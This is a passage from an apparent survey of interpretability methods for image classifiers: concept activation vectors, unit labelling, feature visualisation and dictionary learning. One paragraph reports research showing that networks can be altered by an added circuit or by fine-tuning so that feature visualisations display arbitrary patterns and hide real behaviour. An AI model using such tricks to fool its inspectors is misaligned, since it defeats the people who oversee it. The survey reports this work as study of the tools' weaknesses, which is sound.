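where τ(x) is the standard error of the derivative, estimated from how much the CAV varies, and κ sets how sharp the vote is. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero. With κ = 1, and if the errors follow a normal distribution, the vote is the probability that the true derivative is positive.

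Here are the five zebra images again, assuming a standard error of 0.1 for each.

| Derivative | TCAV vote | α-TCAV vote | Derivative lowered by 0.06 | TCAV vote | α-TCAV vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.34 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.10 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.04 | 1 | 0.66 |
| −0.20 | 0 | 0.02 | −0.26 | 0 | 0.00 |
| 0.30 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.69 | −0.01 | 0 | 0.46 |
| **Average** | **0.80** | **0.71** | | **0.60** | **0.62** |

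The same shift now lowers the score by 0.09 instead of 0.20. The gradual vote also corrects an oddity in the original definition, which assigns a vote of 0 to an image with a derivative of exactly zero, as if the concept counted against the class.

Schnoor and colleagues disagree with Wenkmann and Garreau about how to use a limited number of example pictures. They would use all of them for one CAV instead of splitting them among several. Assuming normally distributed errors of known size, they prove that for a suitable κ, the score from a single CAV has the same average as the score from several and no larger variance. In tests on bird photographs with up to 400 example pictures, the single-CAV method had the lowest variance of the four methods they compared, and it ranked concepts in almost the same order as the multi-run method.

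A stable score can still be wrong. In the bird tests, Schnoor and colleagues computed reference directions both by pooling all species and comparing birds with an attribute to birds without it, and by making that comparison within each species and then averaging. The share of images with a positive derivative could differ considerably between the two methods, because some attributes are much more common in some species. The pooled direction may therefore describe the species as well as the attribute, and smoothing the votes cannot separate them.

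### Concepts that occur together

This is confounding, and it can also affect covariance-based CAVs. If the activation is again (c + n, n), but n rises by 0.5 on average whenever c rises by 1, the covariance formula gives (1.5, 0.5) instead of the true writer, (1, 0), because it includes the changes due to n.

Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, deal with this by analysing all the available concepts at once. For each concept, they ask how much of the variance in a layer's activations it explains once the other concepts, and the outcome the network was trained to predict, have had a chance to explain it. ICON works as follows:

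1. Put every concept, the outcome and every unit on a common scale.
2. Find the weighted mix of concepts and the weighted mix of units that have the largest covariance with each other. The outcome counts as one of the concepts here.
3. Subtract what this pair of mixes accounts for and look for another pair, stopping when a new pair would add less than 1%.
4. Within each pair, let the concepts explain the variance one at a time, starting with the one that has the largest weight. Each concept gets credit only for what the earlier ones left unexplained.
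5. Add up each concept's credit over all pairs. The credits and the unexplained share sum to 100%.

Suppose that a mix of units exactly follows sex, and that income has a correlation of 0.8 with sex in the test data. On its own, income explains 0.8², or 64%, of the variance in that mix. If sex has the larger weight, it goes first and explains all the variance, leaving none for income. This order is a convention, because the data cannot determine which of two correlated concepts should be credited with the variance they share. Rane and colleagues chose a rule that makes false alarms less likely. When two concepts have nearly equal weights, a small change in the data could reverse the order and move the shared credit from one to the other.

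The first test of ICON used simulated images of coloured shapes and 90 small networks. Of 100 candidate concepts, 15 affected the images. The other 85 had a true importance of zero, but many were correlated with concepts that mattered. Each method received 500 images and 30 of the concepts. The error in the next table is half the sum of the absolute differences between the estimated and true shares, so 0 is a perfect answer and 1 is complete disagreement.

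| Layer | ICON's error | Best rival's error | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-to-last hidden layer | 0.34 | 0.52 | Variance explained by each concept alone |
| Last hidden layer | 0.22 | 0.39 | Variance lost when a joint regression omits the concept |
| Final score | 0.15 | 0.14 | Variance lost when a joint regression omits the concept |

ICON was clearly better in the hidden layers but had no advantage at the final score, because that score is a single number that ordinary regression handles well. Its main strength was rejecting irrelevant concepts. When the correlation between irrelevant and relevant concepts rose from 0 to 0.6, linear probes gave the irrelevant ones 8 to 12 times as much importance as before, while the importance ICON gave them rose by at most 20%. The benchmark favours methods that measure shares of variance, since it defines the true answer as a share of variance.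 Rane and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison with probes and CAVs less than fair, but the best competing methods in the table also measure variance.

The second test used photographs of skin lesions. Rane and colleagues trained a VGG-16 to diagnose them without showing it a microscope-lens artefact. They then examined the model using test sets in which they had added the artefact to between 10% and 90% of the melanomas. ICON assigned the artefact less than 1% of the importance in the last two layers on every set. The linear probe's figure rose with the correlation between artefact and melanoma, reaching 12%.

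Rane and colleagues repeated the test with a timestamp that had not appeared in any training images, using a model that had learned to rely on the microscope artefact. ICON again stayed below 1%. Covariance-based CAVs gave the timestamp about 9%, and ordinary CAVs varied between 0.5% and 11%. In both tests, they took the correct answer to be zero, because a network cannot learn to rely on something absent from its training images. This assumption is reasonable, though an unfamiliar object can still affect a network's output.

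A method that never detected anything would also have passed those tests, so Rane and colleagues trained nine more models with the microscope artefact on 10% to 90% of the melanomas. The percentage ICON gave for the artefact in the final scores rose from about zero in the clean model to 43% in the most heavily affected one. In that model, the artefact was responsible for 7 percentage points of accuracy, which ICON's percentages do not measure.

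Finally, Rane and colleagues applied ICON to two networks that analyse brain scans, where nobody knew in advance which concepts the networks used. One network identified binge drinkers with 60% accuracy, and ICON attributed its final score mainly to sex. When they retrained the network on data in which sex and binge drinking were uncorrelated, accuracy fell to 53.3%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The original network had apparently learned mostly a difference between men's and women's brains.

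The other network estimated age. The linear probe ranked employment status as the most important concept after age. Retired people tend to be old, so a good estimate of someone's age helps predict whether they work, even if the network has learned nothing about employment. ICON gave employment status almost no importance and attributed 77% of the variance in the output to age. A separate statistical test found no significant link between the network's output and employment after accounting for age and seven other concepts.

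ICON can only divide the variance among the concepts it is given, and only to the extent that the layer encodes them linearly. In the age network, about 22% of the variance in the output remained unexplained. This could come from concepts missing from the list or from listed concepts encoded nonlinearly, and ICON cannot distinguish the two. Later layers also may not use a concept that explains variation in an earlier one. Both the clean and the affected skin models encoded the microscope artefact in their early layers, but in the clean model it faded before the output. Rane and colleagues therefore advise following each concept through several layers and checking any suspicious one with a separate test, such as the retraining they used for binge drinking.

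## What does a single unit respond to?

With probes and CAVs, researchers start from a concept and look for it in a layer. They can also start from one unit, such as a channel of a convolutional network, and ask which concept activates it. They can look at the images that activate the unit most, label it in words, or generate a new image that activates it strongly. These methods describe what raises the unit's activation but don't show what later layers do with that activation.

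### The most strongly activating images

The simplest approach is to run a large collection of images through the network and look at the few that activate the unit most. When the unit is a channel, it has a value at every position, so researchers rank the images by the channel's average or highest value. They often also highlight the region of each image where the channel was most active. If the top 15 images all show wheels, the natural guess is that the unit responds to wheels.

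The top 15 images are only 0.03% of a collection of 50,000. They wouldn't reveal whether the unit also responds at half strength to thousands of plates, clocks and coins, in which case "round thing" would be a better label.

The top images also usually have several things in common. Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, describe a unit in a scene classifier that responds to grass near animals but not to grass alone. Its top images all contain both grass and animals, so they can't show whether the unit needs both. Images of empty fields would show that grass alone isn't enough, but they aren't among the top images because the unit doesn't respond to them.

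The collection matters too. A unit that responds to something rare in the collection will have top images of whatever comes closest.

### Matching a unit to labelled pixels

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the person looking at top images with an automatic comparison. They merged several existing datasets into one called Broden, which labels more than 1,000 concepts, including objects, parts, materials and colours. Most labels say which pixels show the concept, though labels for scenes and textures cover the whole image. The method treats each channel as if it were trying to outline one of these concepts:

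1. Run every Broden image through the network and record the channel's activation map.
2. Find the threshold that only 0.5% of the map's values exceed, counting all positions in all images.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the image and mark the pixels above the threshold.
4. For each concept, count the pixels that are both marked and labelled, and divide by the pixels that are marked, labelled or both. This ratio is the intersection over union (IoU).
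5. Give the channel the concept with the highest IoU, provided it is above 0.04. Otherwise leave the channel without a label.

Suppose the whole collection has 10,000 pixels, so that the channel marks 50 of them.

| Concept | Labelled pixels | Marked and labelled | Marked or labelled | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wheel | 120 | 30 | 140 | 0.21 |
| car | 600 | 45 | 605 | 0.07 |
| dog | 400 | 2 | 448 | 0.004 |

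More of the marked pixels lie on cars than on wheels, but the channel misses most of each car, so "wheel" wins.

The cut-off of 0.04 is easy to meet for small concepts. If a channel marks 50 pixels and a concept covers 50, an overlap of four pixels is enough. The cut-off is hard to meet for large concepts, because a channel that marks 0.5% of the pixels can't score above 0.04 on a concept that covers 12.5% of them. Bau and colleagues report that changing the cut-off changed the number of labelled channels but not the ranking of the networks they compared.

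Network Dissection tested its automatic labels with human raters on AlexNet, an early convolutional network, trained here to recognise scenes. Among channels that people had already found interpretable, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels in the last convolutional layer and 37% in the first, compared with 91% and 82% of labels written by people. The automatic labels did worse in early layers partly because Broden, the dataset that supplies them, has few words for the simple patterns those layers respond to.

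Bau and colleagues also used the method to test whether individual units are worth studying. They applied a random rotation to the 256 channels of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, which turned each channel into a mixture of all of them. The rotation loses no information, but the number of different concepts that matched a channel fell by 80%. In that layer, the original channels therefore match nameable concepts far better than random directions do, even though many individual channels are hard to name.

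### Descriptions in words

Network Dissection can't find a concept that Broden doesn't label. MILAN, the method of Hernandez and colleagues, writes free descriptions instead, such as "the top boundaries of horizontal objects". They took the 15 images that most activate each unit, highlighted the active regions, and asked three people to say what the regions had in common. They did this for about 20,000 units in seven networks and used the answers to train a captioning model. For a new unit with highlighted regions E, MILAN looks for the description d with the highest value of

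log p(d | E) − λ log p(d)

The first term is high if a person would be likely to describe these regions as d. The second penalises phrases that people use for many different units, and λ, which Hernandez and colleagues set to 0.2, controls the size of the penalty. Suppose people would call these regions "animals" with probability 0.3 and "dog faces" with probability 0.2, while the overall probabilities of the two descriptions are 0.2 and 0.001. The scores are then −0.88 for "animals" and −0.23 for "dog faces", so MILAN chooses the second description, which is less likely but more informative.

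On four networks left out of the training data, MILAN's descriptions were closer than Network Dissection's to those written by people. MILAN still made odd mistakes, such as calling brass instruments noodle dishes.

CLIP made it possible to label units without human descriptions. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) starts with any set of images and any list of words. CLIP scores how well each word fits each image, so each word has one score per image. The unit being studied also has one activation per image, and CLIP-Dissect labels it with the word whose scores best match its activations. The images need no labels, and the method took four minutes to describe every unit in five layers of a ResNet-50.

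The results depend heavily on how "best match" is defined. Plain cosine similarity between the two lists worked badly, probably because the many images that barely activate the unit together outweigh the few that activate it strongly. Oikarinen and Weng therefore used a score that, like MILAN's, focuses on the strongly activating images and penalises words that fit everything.

Each unit in a classifier's final layer stands for a known class, so its label can be checked against the class name. Oikarinen and Weng did this for a scene classifier, using the 267 classes whose names were also in Broden's vocabulary. CLIP-Dissect named 58% of them correctly and Network Dissection 44%, although only Network Dissection had pixel labels. The list of candidate words limits how good the labels can be. For an ImageNet classifier, the average similarity in meaning between labels and true class names was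 0.53 when the list held 20,000 common English words and 0.97 when it held the class names themselves. Hidden units have no known correct labels. Oikarinen and Weng checked 500 of them at random and found the description a good match for about two thirds.

*Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes what these methods have in common as a search for the concept most similar to the unit's activations, where each concept is a function that gives the probability that an image shows it. The search can fail because the right concept isn't among the candidates or because the similarity measure favours the wrong one.

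*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem of missing candidates by generating new ones. A language model receives a list of concepts with their scores for the unit, then proposes a new concept. An image generator produces five pictures of that concept, and the unit's average activation on them becomes the concept's score. After ten rounds, the language model proposes a broader concept that summarises the best three, and the highest-scoring concept becomes the unit's label. For one unit, the search started from "pool table" and found that "weightlifting" produced stronger activations.

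### Is the description right?

The usual way to check a unit's label is to show people the images that activate the unit most and ask whether the label fits. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses an imaginary unit that responds only to pets to explain why this isn't enough. The test images show two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo.

| Label | Share of activating images that fit the label | Share of images fitting the label that activate the unit | IoU |
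|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The first column of scores measures only whether the label fits the activating images, so "animal", which is too broad, scores as well as "pet". In the second column, "pet" ties with "dog", which is too narrow. IoU penalizes both kinds of error.

Oikarinen and colleagues devised two tests for the scores used to judge how well a concept describes a unit. The first randomly deletes half of the positive labels from a correct set, which makes the concept too narrow. The second adds as many false positives to the correct set as there are true ones, which makes the concept too broad. A sound score should drop in both cases. Of 18 scores in use or proposed, five passed reliably: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, IoU and the area under the precision-recall curve. Most failures involved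 rare concepts.

One popular score that fails is the AUC, which here is the chance that a random image of the concept activates the unit more than a random other image does. Suppose a unit responds equally to all 10 cats in a collection of 1,000 images and to nothing else, and half of the cats are black. "Cat" gets an AUC of 1. The wrong label "black cat" still gets 0.997 if ties count as half, because only 5 of the 995 images without a black cat activate the unit. The correlation between label and activation falls from 1 to 0.71, which is much easier to notice.

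On DINOv3, Zaigrajew and colleagues report an average AUC of 0.94 for LINE and at most 0.76 for the three other methods. LINE also had the highest correlation between a unit's activation on each image and SigLIP's score for how well the label fitted that image, but it was only about 0.03. The AUC test favours LINE because it uses generated images, and LINE chooses labels by how strongly generated images activate the unit. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) also checks labels by constructing images of the proposed concept and measuring how the unit responds. This kind of check can expose a wrong label but can't easily expose one that is too narrow, because it doesn't test what else activates the unit.

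A near-zero correlation between a concept and a unit's activation doesn't prove that the concept is a false label for the unit. If the concept appears in one image in 1,000 and raises the unit's activation by two standard deviations, the correlation is only about 0.06. The label may correctly describe how the unit responds to those images but explain almost none of the variation in its activation across all images.

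Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, measured correlation with human raters. Having three people check each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images would cost around $600 per label. They cut this to $0.72 by showing raters 90 images per label, mostly ones likely to affect the result, judging by SigLIP's predictions and the unit's activations, and then correcting for the uneven selection. Raters also made mistakes about 13% of the time, so a concept present in one image in 1,000 would produce roughly 130 false alarms for each true case. To correct for these errors, they combined the ratings with a prior probability that the concept was present, using either the same low figure for every image or SigLIP's estimate.

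They compared five methods on 100 units from each of two ImageNet classifiers, a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B/16. Apart from CLIP-Dissect, these were:

- **Linear Explanations**, which chooses concepts to predict the unit's activation over its whole range.
- **INVERT**, which picks the class name with the best AUC.
- **MAIA**, a language-model agent that can generate and edit images to test its guesses.
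- **Describe-and-Dissect**, which captions the most activating image regions and has a language model summarise the captions.

The table averages the correlations over the two networks.

| Method | Same prior for all images | SigLIP's prior |
|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| MAIA | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| INVERT | 0.10 | 0.14 |

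Linear Explanations scored highest, and Oikarinen and colleagues think this is because the other methods concentrate on the highest activations. But this version of Linear Explanations also used SigLIP to choose its labels, so it has an advantage in the right-hand column. In the other column it still led CLIP-Dissect by about 0.03 on each network, slightly more than the standard error of either score (between 0.01 and 0.02). It is clearer that the elaborate language-model methods did not beat the simple ones. All the correlations are low. Even at 0.22, a one-concept label accounts for about 5% of the variation in a unit's activation, although rating errors account for some of the shortfall.

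There may also be units that no short label could fit. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out, a network can use concepts for which people have no words.

### Generating an image that activates the unit

Feature visualisation avoids words and doesn't depend on what happens to be in an image collection. It treats the question as an optimisation problem. If f(x) is the unit's activation for an image x, the aim is to find

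x* = argmax f(x)

Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, explain the standard way of doing this. Start with a random image, compute how f changes with each pixel, change the pixels a little in the direction that raises f, and repeat:

x ← x + η ∇f(x)

Here η is the step size. This is like training, except that the network stays fixed and the image changes. The result is usually only a local maximum, so different starting images can lead to different pictures. For a class unit such as "bee", researchers maximise the raw score rather than the probability computed from it, since the probability can also rise when the scores of other classes fall.

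Without further constraints, the process produces an image that looks like coloured static. A 224-by-224 colour image has 150,528 numbers. If changing any one of them by 1 changes the unit's activation by just 0.001, then changing each by 0.01 in the right direction raises it by about 1.5, although nobody could see the difference. Such small, coordinated changes tend to be fine-grained noise. Adversarial examples, which are images altered imperceptibly to fool a classifier, exploit the same weakness.

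Chris Olah and colleagues reduced this problem in 2017 with a Fourier parameterisation. They described the image as a sum of waves, from broad shading to fine grain, and optimised the strengths of the waves instead of the pixels. This change does not suppress fine noise by itself, although Zhu and Cangelosi say it does. With plain gradient ascent, optimising equally scaled waves gives the same sequence of images as optimising pixels. Scaling each wave to match its typical strength in photographs, where fine waves are weak, does help. If a wave's scale is one divided by its frequency, a wave ten times finer changes 100 times more slowly. Researchers also shift, rotate or resize the image slightly at every step, so that patterns depending on exact pixel positions stop working.

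Magnitude-constrained optimisation (MACO), which Fel and coauthors proposed in 2023, fixes the strength of each wave that makes up the image at its average across natural images. The optimiser can change only the phases, which determine where the waves line up to form edges and shapes. The image therefore can't contain more fine grain than a typical photograph.

### Matching real activations

Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, found that both methods still filled images with repeated fragments, especially in newer networks. Their method matches the generated image to reference images instead of maximising the activation. The references are photographs of the class for a class unit, and the most activating image patches for a hidden unit. The method adjusts the generated image until each channel in several earlier layers has roughly the same set of values as it has for the references.

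VITAL matches the generated image's activations to those of reference images by sorting the values in each channel. If a channel has the values 5, 1 and 2 at three positions in the generated image, and 4, 0 and 9 in a reference image, the largest value should become 9, the next 4 and the smallest 0, so the targets are 9, 0 and 4. High values can appear anywhere in the image, but there must be the right number of them. If dog photographs strongly activate an eye channel at two places, a picture with 40 eyes is a bad match. For hidden units, VITAL also weights the values by how much they contribute to the unit's activation. Otherwise a unit for birds' beaks might produce a picture of grass because many of its reference images contain grass.

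Görgün and colleagues used CLIP to identify the class from visualizations of class units. The table gives the percentage CLIP identified correctly, with photographs for comparison.

| | ResNet-50 | ViT-L/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Fourier method | 6.7 | 1.7 |
| MACO | 12.9 | 3.9 |
| VITAL | 66.6 | 68.2 |
| Photographs | 69.1 | 64.8 |

For the transformer, CLIP recognised VITAL's pictures more often than photographs. The test evidently gives higher scores to pictures that are typical of a class, which isn't quite the same as showing what the unit responds to.

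In a study with 58 people, VITAL's pictures also got higher ratings than those of the other methods, and people's free descriptions of them came closer to the true class. For hidden units, however, participants judged how well a picture matched the unit's most activating images, and VITAL builds its pictures to resemble those images. This also removes one of the original attractions of feature visualisation, because a picture based on the top images is unlikely to reveal anything they don't show.

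### Do generated images help, and can they mislead?

In 2021, Judy Borowski and colleagues tested whether generated images help people predict how a unit will respond. Participants saw either generated images or photographs that activated a unit very strongly or very weakly. They then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more. With images made by Olah's method, they were right 82% of the time, well above the 50% expected from guessing. With photographs, which had been meant only as a baseline, they were right 92% of the time.

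Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found a flaw in this kind of task. They replaced the strongly activating examples with photographs from the middle of the unit's range, which reveal almost nothing about what it responds to. Participants should then have been guessing, but they still scored 60% for a ResNet-50 and 54% for a vision transformer. Apparently, they could use the weakly activating examples to rule out one of the two answers. Scores from such tasks therefore overstate how well people understand a unit. This flaw doesn't by itself explain the ten-point advantage of photographs, since participants could eliminate answers with either kind of example.

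Borowski's result applies to the older Fourier images. Görgün and colleagues compared only methods of generating images in their studies with people, so those studies don't show whether VITAL's pictures would work better than photographs.

Robert Geirhos and colleagues raised a more basic doubt in 2023. They showed that a designer can add a small circuit to a network to detect whether the input looks like a natural image. If it does, the unit behaves as before; otherwise, it responds to an arbitrary pattern chosen by the designer. Gradient ascent starts from noise, so it produces that pattern, which is unrelated to how the unit responds to photographs. In 2024, Dilyara Bareeva and colleagues manipulated visualisations by fine-tuning a network, without changing its architecture. Their result addresses the objection that no ordinary network contains such a circuit and that an inspector might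 notice one.

Geirhos and colleagues also found that ordinary, unmanipulated networks process feature visualisations very differently from natural images. Görgün and colleagues later saw something similar when they compared activations in a ResNet-50's second-to-last layer for photographs and generated pictures of five dog breeds. In a two-dimensional map of the activations, the photographs formed five separate groups, while the pictures from the Fourier method all landed on one spot far from any of them. VITAL's pictures fell inside the right groups, as one would expect from a method that matches real activations. This probably makes accidental errors less likely, but it does not protect against a developer who wants to hide something.

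### Units with several meanings

A single label or picture will mislead if a unit responds to unrelated things. One unit Hernandez and colleagues examined was active for both dog faces and cupcakes, but MILAN's description left out the cupcakes.

It can be hard to tell whether a unit is polysemantic, because images that look nothing alike can share a meaning. The best-known examples are the "multimodal neurons" that Gabriel Goh and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2021 in a convolutional version of CLIP. One responded to photographs of spiders, to the comic-book character Spider-Man and to the written word "spider". Sorting its top images by appearance would suggest several concepts, even though they all share one topic. The same research showed that mixing words with pictures can cause errors. CLIP classified an apple as an iPod when it had a paper label saying "iPod" stuck to it.

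Descriptions that combine several concepts give some idea of how much a single label leaves out. Linear Explanations can describe a unit as a weighted sum of concepts, such as three parts dog and two parts cat. Oikarinen and colleagues tested a version that builds its descriptions from ImageNet's class labels, using SigLIP in place of human raters. In the ResNet-50, the average correlation rose from 0.18 with one concept per unit to 0.29 with about four. In the vision transformer, it rose from 0.27 with one concept to 0.32 with about two. Some of this gain must come from polysemantic units, but not all of it. A unit that responds to dogs in general might need several breeds in its description because the labels have no general term for dogs.

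*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (Kopf, Feldhus et al., 2025) presents a method that looks directly for a unit's separate meanings. PRISM collects 1,000 pieces of text from the top 1% of the unit's activations, sorts them into five groups by meaning, and asks a language model to describe each group. The unit probably has one meaning if the five descriptions are similar, and is probably polysemantic, meaning it has several, if they are very different. The paper tests PRISM only on language models, but the steps could be adapted to images.

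For units in the language model GPT-2 XL, the best of PRISM's five descriptions had an average AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.64 for an older method that gives one description. PRISM has an advantage here because it gets five attempts. A fairer baseline is the best of five descriptions written for other units, which scored 0.65 when Kopf and colleagues tested it. PRISM's higher score still suggests that at least one description usually captures something real about the unit. It is weaker evidence about the other four, whose quality matters just as much when the aim is to list everything a unit responds to. The average over all five was 0.65, about the same as for the older method's single description.

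## Can concepts be found without naming them in advance?

A probe can only detect a concept that somebody has labelled, and a single unit often responds to several concepts. In dictionary learning, an algorithm searches for directions, rather than single units, from which it can reconstruct a layer's activations. This requires no concept labels, and people name the directions afterwards.

### The dictionary-learning objective

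Suppose a researcher records n activations from one layer, each a list of d numbers. Dictionary learning looks for the matrices Z and D that minimise

‖A − ZD‖²

- **A** is the activation matrix, with n rows and d columns. Each row is one activation.
- **D** is the dictionary, with c rows and d columns. Each row is an atom.
- **Z** holds the codes, with n rows and c columns. Each row lists how much of each atom goes into one activation.
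- **‖ ‖²** is the sum of the squares of all the entries, so the objective is the total squared error of the reconstruction.

For a single activation, this is the weighted sum from the linear representation hypothesis, except that the algorithm has to find both the weights and the atoms.

The error alone does not determine which atoms are right. If M is any invertible c-by-c matrix, replacing D with MD and Z with ZM⁻¹ leaves the product unchanged, although each new atom may be a mixture of the old ones. A method therefore has to restrict Z or D. In *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023) showed that the main concept-discovery methods all minimise this error and differ only in their restrictions.

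### A wheel on grass

A layer with three units might have two atoms, "wheel" = (2, 0, 1) and "grass" = (0, 3, 1). A patch showing a wheel on grass would then have the activation (2, 3, 2), the sum of the two atoms.

Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) allows no negative numbers in Z or D, so it can add concepts but not subtract them. It describes the patch exactly by adding the wheel and grass concepts, each with a weight of 1.

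Clustering can use only one atom. Using "wheel" leaves (0, 3, 1) unexplained, a squared error of 10, while using "grass" leaves (2, 0, 1), a squared error of 5. The result is therefore "grass", and the description omits the wheel. Wheels on grass could have a separate cluster, but ten concepts that combined freely would need up to 1,023 clusters.

Principal component analysis (PCA) requires perpendicular atoms. The dot product of "wheel" and "grass" is 1, so PCA cannot return both. If one atom pointed along "wheel", the other would point along (−0.4, 3, 0.8), which is grass minus a fifth of a wheel. These two atoms also rebuild the patch exactly, but a patch of plain grass would then appear to contain 0.2 of a wheel. The second atom also has a negative value, which a layer ending in ReLU cannot produce.

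NMF can also find the wrong concepts. If every wheel in the data appeared with at least as much grass, the atoms "wheel on grass" and "grass" would fit just as well as "wheel" and "grass", so the objective would not favour the pair that a person would choose.

### ACE, ICE and CRAFT

*Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) introduced ACE, which finds concepts by clustering. ACE takes 50 images of one class and divides each image three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments, to capture objects, parts and textures. It resizes every segment to the network's input size, computes its activation, and sorts the activations into 25 clusters. It then keeps the 40 segments nearest each cluster's centre and drops clusters that come from only a few images. The cluster centres are the atoms, and each row of Z has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere.

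*Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (Zhang, Madumal and colleagues, 2020) presents ICE, which takes its activations from whole images instead of segments. Each row of A holds the activations at one position in a late convolutional layer, for images of one class. Factorising A allows a position to contain several concepts in different amounts. It also makes the explanation reversible, because ZD approximates the original activations and the rest of the network can process it. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the activations with ZD, using 30 or more concepts per class, accuracy fell by 2–5%.

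The original ICE paper requires Z and D to be non-negative, so ICE uses NMF, but two later papers describe it differently. Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, say that ICE's atoms must be perpendicular, and Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, label it PCA. Zhang and colleagues tested PCA and clustering as alternatives, which may explain the confusion. Rocchi and colleagues also argue that all these methods only add concepts together, which is true of the original ICE but not of the version in their formula.

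*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) also uses NMF but changes what goes into A. It collects the images that the network assigns to a class, including those it misclassifies, and cuts them into rectangular crops. It averages each crop's activation over all positions and factorises the results into 25 atoms. For a new image, it keeps D fixed and solves for the non-negative weights that best rebuild the activation.

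CRAFT can also split a concept that is hard to recognise. Late layers tend to merge everything that belongs to a class, so CRAFT takes the 10% of crops where that concept is strongest and factorises their activations again at an earlier layer.

Fel, Picard and colleagues criticise ICE for treating grass at the bottom and top of an image as different concepts. ICE's factorisation does not require this, because all positions share one dictionary. The two could still get different atoms if the network represented them differently.

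The 2023 comparison by Fel, Boutin and colleagues shows the drawbacks of each restriction. The table gives their results for the last layer of a ResNet-50, averaged over ten ImageNet classes. The last column measures how much the atoms changed when the method used different subsets of the data.

| Method | Relative error | Share of weights equal to zero | Change in atoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.54 | 0 | 0.38 |
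| Clustering | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.08 |
| NMF | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.14 |

PCA has the smallest error, as a standard theorem guarantees, but it uses every atom for every activation, and its atoms are the least repeatable. NMF's error is almost as small, and its atoms are much more repeatable.

### How much a concept matters to a class

A concept can help rebuild activations without affecting the network's answer. If many photographs of St Bernards show grass, a good dictionary needs a grass atom, but the network may not use grass to recognise the breed.

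Fel, Boutin and colleagues treat importance as an attribution problem. Heat maps measure how a class score responds to changes in pixels, and the same techniques can measure how it responds to changes in the codes. Let h be the part of the network after the chosen layer, and let z be the code of one image. The rebuilt activation is zD and its class score is h(zD). There are several ways to measure the importance of concept i:

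- **Gradient:** the derivative of h(zD) with respect to zᵢ. This is the directional derivative that TCAV uses, with an atom in place of the CAV. ACE and ICE rely on it.
- **Occlusion:** the drop in the score when zᵢ becomes zero.
- **Total Sobol index:** the share of the score's variation that involves concept i. CRAFT multiplies each weight by its own random number between 0 and 1, repeats this many times, and measures how much the score still varies on average when only concept i's multiplier changes. Dividing this by the total variance gives the index.

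Suppose the score for "car" is the first unit plus the third. The patch (2, 3, 2) scores 4, of which the wheel contributes 3 and the grass 1. The gradient and occlusion both recover these contributions. The Sobol indices are 0.9 and 0.1, because variance grows with the square of the effect. They ignore the effect's sign, so grass would still get 0.1 if it lowered the score by 1. Clustering kept only the grass, so its reconstruction would score 1 instead of 4.

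These measures agree so closely because the example's score is linear. Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues prove in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (2026) that when everything after the chosen layer is linear, the contributions, plus a constant, equal the score computed from the reconstructed activation. The typical gap between that total and the network's real score is at most L times the typical reconstruction error, where L is the fastest rate at which the score can change with the activation. If the reconstruction is poor, the contributions can therefore add up correctly but explain a prediction the network did not make.

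Schnake, Schöppenthau and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries*, close this gap by treating the unexplained remainder as an extra atom. They build their dictionary from image patterns chosen in advance rather than from activations, but the idea would also work in a hidden layer. The extra atom makes the total exact, but if the remainder were large, much of the prediction would be attributed to something unnamed.

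A concept's importance can also vary within a class. Fel, Boutin and colleagues found that peel texture was the most important concept for a ResNet-50 in 90% of lemon images. When the most important concept was a pile of round yellow objects, the network was right only 40% of the time. Peel texture also led it to classify an orange as a lemon.

Fel, Picard and colleagues compared Sobol indices with TCAV scores by removing concepts in order of importance. The class score fell faster when they followed the Sobol ranking, so that ranking had placed the influential concepts nearer the top. The test somewhat favours Sobol indices because they are also calculated by shrinking concept weights towards zero.

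### Showing concepts to people

An atom is a list of numbers, so people need examples to interpret it. ICE shows the images with the highest average weight for a concept and highlights the positions where the weight is above the midpoint of its range. CRAFT shows the crops with the highest weights. It also makes a heat map for each concept by tracing the concept's weight back through the factorisation to the pixels.

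In one of CRAFT's examples, a ResNet-50 classified a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as a shovel. The two most influential concepts looked like dirt and ski pants, and people clearing snow with shovels often wear ski pants. The researchers chose these names by looking at crops, which carries the same risks as naming a unit from its top images.

Ghorbani and colleagues tested whether ACE's clusters made sense to people. Thirty participants had to find the odd one out among six images. They were right 99% of the time for ACE's concepts and 97% for concepts that people had labelled by hand. When asked to describe a concept in one word, 56% on average gave the most common word or a synonym. These results show that the clusters were coherent, but not that they explain the network, which is harder to show.

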